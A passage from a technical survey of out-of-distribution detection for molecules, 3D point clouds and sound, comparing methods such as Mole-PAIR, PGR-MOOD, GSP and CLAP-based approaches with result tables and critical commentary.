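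They compared Mole-PAIR with six older detectors, none of which uses text. MSP, ODIN and Energy use the outputs of a classifier trained on the known molecules, and Mahalanobis, LOF and KNN measure how far a new molecule is from the known ones. The table shows the results with MiniMol, an encoder for molecular graphs. As in the image tests, the 95% in FPR95 refers to ID inputs.

| Data | Shift | AUROC, best older detector | AUROC, Mole-PAIR | FPR95, Mole-PAIR |
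|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50 | Scaffold | 68.5% | 97.0% | 17.8% |
| IC50 | Scaffold | 65.5% | 98.3% | 8.4% |
| HIV | Scaffold | 56.2% | 77.7% | 62.4% |
| PCBA | Scaffold | 64.2% | 92.4% | 34.8% |
| ZINC | Scaffold | 63.8% | 61.4% | 92.5% |
| EC50 | Size | 85.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| IC50 | Size | 76.5% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| HIV | Size | 92.1% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| PCBA | Size | 73.5% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| ZINC | Size | 68.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
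| EC50 | Assay | 57.2% | 71.1% | 82.3% |
| IC50 | Assay | 61.4% | 66.0% | 86.1% |

The comparison favours Mole-PAIR because the older detectors get no OOD molecules for training. The near-perfect results on size are also less impressive if the split depends only on the number of atoms, because counting atoms would then separate the groups without any training.

Assay shift remains difficult to detect even with 2,000 OOD examples. He and colleagues write that Mole-PAIR lowered FPR95 to below 20% on assay splits, but their table lists 82% to 89% across the two encoders they tested. The higher figures are plausible, since a molecule's structure indicates its assay only if different experiments happened to use different kinds of compounds. On the ZINC scaffold split, Mole-PAIR did worse than the best older detector with both encoders.

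On the HIV size split, MSP had an AUROC of 19.4%, far below chance, so the classifier was usually more confident about the OOD molecules than about the known ones.

### Comparing molecules with generated prototypes

Shen and colleagues use no real OOD molecules. Their first detector used a diffusion model, which learns to generate molecules by removing random noise in many steps. The detector added noise to each test molecule, reconstructed it and measured how similar the reconstruction was to the original. Because the model had learned from ID molecules, it should reconstruct them better than OOD ones. But reconstructing every molecule was slow, and the similarity scores of ID and OOD molecules overlapped because many molecules share parts such as benzene rings.

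The improved method, PGR-MOOD, generates a set of typical ID molecules, called prototypes, in advance. It makes one prototype for each batch of 128 training molecules, so 10,000 training molecules give 79 prototypes. It guides the generation to keep each prototype close to the molecules in its batch and far from artificial OOD molecules, which it creates by perturbing the diffusion model's parameters. A test molecule's score is its similarity to the closest prototype.

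The similarity comes from a distance that matches the atoms of two molecules with each other:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Bigl[\alpha\,\bigl(A_1(i,j)-A_2(k,l)\bigr)^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert X_1(i)-X_2(k)\rVert^2\Bigr]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}.$$

Here $\pi_{ik}$ is the extent to which atom $i$ of the first molecule corresponds to atom $k$ of the second. The first term compares the molecules' bonds, recorded in $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the second compares the properties of their atoms, recorded in $X_1$ and $X_2$. The distance is the lowest total over all possible matchings. Shen and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$.

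PGR-MOOD had a higher AUROC than all seven other detectors in each of the ten tests. Its lead over the second-best detector ranged from 0.9 points on the PCBA scaffold split to 16.2 points on the HIV size split.

| Data | Scaffold | Size | Assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC50 | 91.6% | 93.8% | 83.7% |
| EC50 | 87.5% | 97.7% | 86.7% |
| HIV | 85.6% | 88.4% | No split |
| PCBA | 86.6% | 83.8% | No split |

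The artificial OOD molecules, which play a role similar to negative labels, contributed less than the ID molecules. Removing the objective that uses the artificial molecules lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points, while removing the objective that keeps prototypes close to ID molecules lowered it by 3.3 to 5.9 points.

PGR-MOOD appears much better than Mole-PAIR on assay shift and worse on size shift, but the results are not directly comparable. He and colleagues drew their own samples from DrugOOD and did not test PGR-MOOD. On the EC50 size split, even the simple MSP method had an AUROC of 59.2% in Shen and colleagues' experiment but 44.9% in He and colleagues' experiment with MiniMol.

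Researchers are still developing diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), for example, applies them to molecular complexes.

Neither PGR-MOOD nor Mole-PAIR is zero-shot. PGR-MOOD needs a collection of known molecules and a pretrained diffusion model, and Mole-PAIR needs examples of known and unknown molecules. When the known set expands to include a new group of compounds, the user has to collect molecules from that group and generate new prototypes or retrain the scoring network. A detector based on names would need only the new name and newly selected negative labels, as long as the text encoder connects the name with the right molecules.

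## 3D point clouds and sound

A point cloud represents an object as a set of points in space, usually on its surface. Laser scanners on self-driving cars record vehicles and pedestrians in this form. Researchers have tested both MCM and NegLabel on point clouds, but not on molecules. Some models match sound recordings with text, but no similar test on sound appears to exist.

### How ULIP-2 connects shapes with words

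The detectors for point clouds build on a model from Xue, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *ULIP-2*. It adds an encoder for 3D shapes to the image and text encoders of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Few shapes come with useful captions. The original caption of one statue, for example, gave only its Spanish title, the sculptor and a date. Xue and colleagues therefore generated captions in three steps:

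1. They rendered 12 images of each shape, from viewpoints 30 degrees apart.
2. BLIP-2, a model that describes images, wrote ten descriptions of each image.
3. CLIP compared the descriptions with the image, and they kept the best match.

The 3D encoder then learns with CLIP's training objective, applied separately to pairs of shapes and rendered images and to pairs of shapes and descriptions.

OpenCLIP's encoders stay fixed during this training, so distances between words are the same as in OpenCLIP, and NegMining would select the same negative labels for a given list of class names. Matching a shape to the right words depends on the 3D encoder, which learned from about 800,000 shapes. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs.

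The amount of 3D data matters most when there are many kinds of object to recognise. Trained only on the 52,500 shapes in the older ShapeNet collection, ULIP-2 correctly classified 75.2% of the objects in ModelNet40, which has 40 classes, but only 16.4% in the much more varied Objaverse-LVIS. Adding the 800,000 shapes raised these figures to 84.7% and 50.6%. NegLabel needs a model that can recognise many kinds of object because its word list is long.

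### Spreading scores through the test set

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vision Language Model for Training-Free 3D Point Cloud OOD Detection*, doubted that a model trained on so few shapes could measure similarity to text reliably. Their method, Graph Score Propagation (GSP), also compares the test shapes with each other:

1. GSP puts each ID name into 64 templates, such as "a point cloud model of {}", and encodes the results. It sorts the vectors for each class into three clusters and uses the cluster centres as ID prompts.
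2. It builds a graph that links each ID prompt to the ten most similar test shapes, and each test shape to its nearest neighbours among the others.
3. The ID prompts start with a score of +1 and the test shapes with 0. The scores spread along the edges for five rounds.
4. The 5% of test shapes with the lowest scores become negatives, with a new starting score of −1. The 5% with the highest scores start at +1, like the ID prompts.
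5. The scores spread for another five rounds from these new starting values. A high final score means that a shape is probably ID.

If $S_0$ contains the starting scores, each round computes

$$S_t=\tilde W S_{t-1}+0.5\,S_0 .$$

The matrix $\tilde W$ contains the weights of the edges, scaled down for nodes with many or strong connections.

For example, suppose the prompt "chair" is linked to a complete chair, which is linked to a partly hidden chair. Two lamps are linked only to each other. If all edges have a weight of 1 and the prompt also has an edge to itself, as in GSP, the complete chair scores 0.50 after one round and the partly hidden chair still scores 0. After five rounds, they score 1.25 and 0.66, while both lamps remain at 0. The partly hidden chair gets a positive score although it has no direct link to the prompt. If one lamp then starts the second stage at −1, the other lamp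 also ends with a negative score.

Chen and colleagues use test shapes as negatives instead of text for two reasons. They consider adding "not" to a class name ineffective, and they point out that learning better negative prompts requires complicated training, in some methods with ID examples. Neither reason applies to NegLabel, which uses dictionary words without negation or training. GSP could easily add these words as extra nodes with a score of −1, but Chen and colleagues do not report testing this.

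### Results on synthetic and scanned objects

They tested GSP on five datasets:

- **ShapeNetCore** has 54 classes of synthetic objects in three groups of 18. Each group serves as the known classes in turn, with the other two as unknown.
- **ScanObjectNN** has 2,902 scans of real objects in 15 classes, divided in the same way into groups of five.
- **Sydney Urban Objects** has 631 laser scans from city streets. Movable objects, such as cars and pedestrians, are known, and most of the unknown ones are fixed, such as trees and traffic signs.
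- **nuScenes** has 2,205 objects from laser scans made for self-driving cars.
- **S3DIS** has 8,931 objects from scans of indoor areas. Furniture, doors and windows are known, and parts of the building such as walls and ceilings are unknown.

Both MCM and NegLabel were among the baselines. "Highest cosine" ranks shapes by their similarity to the best ID name, and ZLaP is an earlier method for spreading labels through a graph. These are the AUROC values, averaged over the three groups for the first two datasets:

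| Method | ShapeNetCore | ScanObjectNN | Sydney | nuScenes | S3DIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine, ULIP-2 | 79.1% | 73.2% | 66.2% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| MCM | 78.2% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| NegLabel | 76.4% | 66.6% | 58.4% | 69.7% | 55.4% |
| ZLaP | 79.3% | 68.3% | 58.5% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| GSP | 80.4% | 78.6% | 72.5% | 80.8% | 77.6% |

The order is less clear for FPR95. Chen and colleagues do not specify which group the 95% refers to, so these values are best compared only with each other:

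| Method | ShapeNetCore | ScanObjectNN | Sydney | nuScenes | S3DIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine, ULIP-2 | 57.1% | 76.7% | 83.7% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| MCM | 57.8% | 88.0% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 88.1% |
| NegLabel | 71.6% | 88.3% | 92.7% | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| ZLaP | 69.7% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| GSP | 65.5% | 67.4% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 94.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GSP consistently outperforms the other methods, but this holds only for AUROC. On ShapeNetCore, MCM and the highest cosine both had a lower FPR95 than GSP. On S3DIS, GSP had the highest FPR95 in the table and NegLabel the lowest. GSP's lowest FPR95 was 65.5%, on ShapeNetCore, far too high for a robot or car that has to recognise unfamiliar objects.

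Chen and colleagues attribute GSP's small lead on ShapeNetCore to overlap between that dataset and the model's pretraining data. When the model already matches shapes to names well, the graph has less to correct.

Some known classes also suit text-based scores poorly, such as "clutter" in S3DIS, a word that describes no particular shape. For nuScenes, it is unclear which classes are known. The main text lists cars, buses, trucks and other four-wheeled vehicles as known, but the supplement lists pedestrians, cars and motorcycles as known and puts trucks and buses among the unknown classes. Chen and colleagues also left out nuScenes objects with fewer than 200 points, so the results do not cover distant or barely visible objects.

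### Why NegLabel does worse here than on images

NegLabel had a higher AUROC than MCM on only two of the five datasets, and it beat the highest-cosine score only on nuScenes. On the standard ImageNet test, though, it beat MCM on all four OOD sets.

One likely reason is that the 3D encoder was never trained on most of what the dictionary words describe. The similarity between its embeddings and those words would then be partly random, so a known shape could match some of them by chance. Many of the words also describe things with no characteristic shape. CSP's adjective phrases might have a similar problem, since a point cloud that records only positions cannot show whether a creature is white.

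Results on the three ShapeNetCore groups suggest that the choice of words matters too. With aeroplanes, cars, rifles and similar objects as the known classes, NegLabel had an AUROC of 88.0%, the highest of the zero-shot methods compared, while GSP had 79.7%. With beds, lamps, bookshelves and similar objects as the known classes, NegLabel had 60.6% and GSP had 90.6%. Many of the unknown objects there were also household items, such as cabinets and tables, so NegMining had probably removed many of the words needed to reject them.

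Chen and colleagues do not report which dictionary, number of words, template or temperature they used for NegLabel. On images, changing the template alone made a large difference. NegLabel did not transfer reliably in their experiment, but it might work better with other settings.

### What the graph and the negatives contribute

An experiment on ScanObjectNN added the parts of GSP one at a time:

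| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | 73.2% | 76.7% |
| Shortest path through the graph | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| Spreading scores | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| With three prompts per class | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| With negatives from the test set | 77.3% | 71.4% |
| With both | 78.6% | 67.4% |

Spreading the scores raised AUROC by 3.2 points. The negatives added 0.9 points on their own. With three prompts per class, they added 1.4 points and lowered FPR95 by 6.2 points. But the step that selects the negatives also selects new positives, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the negatives.

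Detection improved as GSP relabelled more of the test shapes, up to 6% of them, and got worse beyond that. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of known shapes among the negatives.

The graph cannot make up for a weak encoder. With PointCLIP V2, which converts point clouds into images for CLIP, GSP raised the AUROC on ScanObjectNN only from 54.0% to 59.7%.

Real examples of the known classes helped more than the negatives. When Chen and colleagues added one shape per known class to the graph, AUROC rose from 78.6% to 82.9% on ScanObjectNN and from 80.4% to 87.2% on ShapeNetCore. With five shapes per class, it reached 86.6% and 95.7%. In ULIP-2, a class name therefore seems to represent its class less well than example shapes do.

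### The need for a batch of test shapes

GSP needs no training or labelled shapes, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a large set of unlabelled test data. Like AdaNeg, ANTS and GLIP-OOD, it therefore falls outside the strict definition of zero-shot detection. For shapes that come in a continuous stream, Chen and colleagues suggest collecting them in batches or adding new ones to the graph as they arrive. The whole ScanObjectNN test took under eight seconds on one graphics card.

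The proportion of unknown shapes in the batch matters as well as the batch's size. In the tests on ShapeNetCore and ScanObjectNN, two thirds of the classes were unknown, so the lowest-scoring 5% of the shapes, which serve as negatives, would mostly be unknown too. If only 1% of the shapes were unknown, at least four fifths of the negatives would be known objects, even if GSP ranked every shape perfectly. These negatives would lower the scores of similar known objects.

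A known class that is missing from the batch can cause the opposite error, because each ID prompt links to its ten nearest shapes, however dissimilar they are. If the batch contains no sofas, the prompt for the known class "sofa" may pass its positive score to unknown objects, such as beds.

### How CLAP matches sounds with text

*CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) applies CLIP's approach to sound. An audio encoder processes a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, and a text encoder processes the caption. CLAP trains both encoders on 128,010 audio-caption pairs.

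To classify a recording, CLAP compares it with prompts such as "this is a sound of [class]" and picks the closest. It reached 82.6% accuracy on ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds in 50 classes, compared with 81.2% when the prompts were only class names and 81% for humans. CLAP was only slightly better than chance at recognising spoken keywords and emotions, which its training captions rarely described.

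In *LAION-Audio-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) later trained CLAP2 on 365 million pairs, nearly as many as CLIP had. The largest CLAP2 model averaged 53.6% on a benchmark of 30 audio tasks, compared with 35.2% for an earlier CLAP model trained on about 634,000 pairs. However, the improvement came from speech and music. On the six tasks with other sounds, CLAP2 scored 27.9% and the earlier model 28.3%, so more data did not improve recognition of the everyday sounds a detector might need to tell apart.

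### Rejecting unknown sounds

No published experiment appears to have used CLAP to reject unknown sounds, either with an ID-only score such as MCM or with negative labels. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes CLAP, tests only recordings from 23 listed classes.

Such a test would have to handle overlapping sounds. *Multi-label Open-set Audio Classification* (2023) defines a task in which the detector identifies every known sound in a recording and decides whether it also contains an unknown one. NegLabel's single score cannot represent both answers. If a recording of a barking dog and an unknown machine matches "dog" and a negative label equally well, the score is 0.5, even though the recording contains a known sound.

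The settings for images may not transfer to sound either. The CLAP model used in *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) has a learned temperature of about 0.054, compared with 0.01 for CLIP. At these temperatures, a label whose cosine similarity is 0.03 higher than another's gets 1.8 times the other's softmax probability in CLAP and 20 times in CLIP. Negated prompts are also unpromising, since *Extending Music Annotation Schemas* (2026) notes that CLAP handles negation poorly.

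Zhou and Wang tested whether CLAP classifies sounds better when it uses a whole batch of unlabelled recordings. Their method averages the audio vectors that CLAP assigns to each class, then classifies the recordings again using these averages and the original text similarities. This raised accuracy by 4.6 to 9.2 points on three datasets, but only when a batch had about 2.5 or more recordings per class. Accuracy fell when there were fewer than about 1.5 per class.

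They also tried spreading labels through a graph of similar recordings, much as GSP spreads scores. On ESC-50, this lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 87.5% in batches of 64 recordings and raised it only to 89.4% in batches of 400. In the smaller batches, 12% of a recording's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, compared with 77% in the larger ones.

These results are for classification, and every recording belonged to a listed class. If dogs and cats are both known classes, a graph that links dog sounds to cat sounds makes classification worse but does not affect rejection. Rejection gets worse only when the graph links known sounds to unknown ones, which the experiment did not measure.
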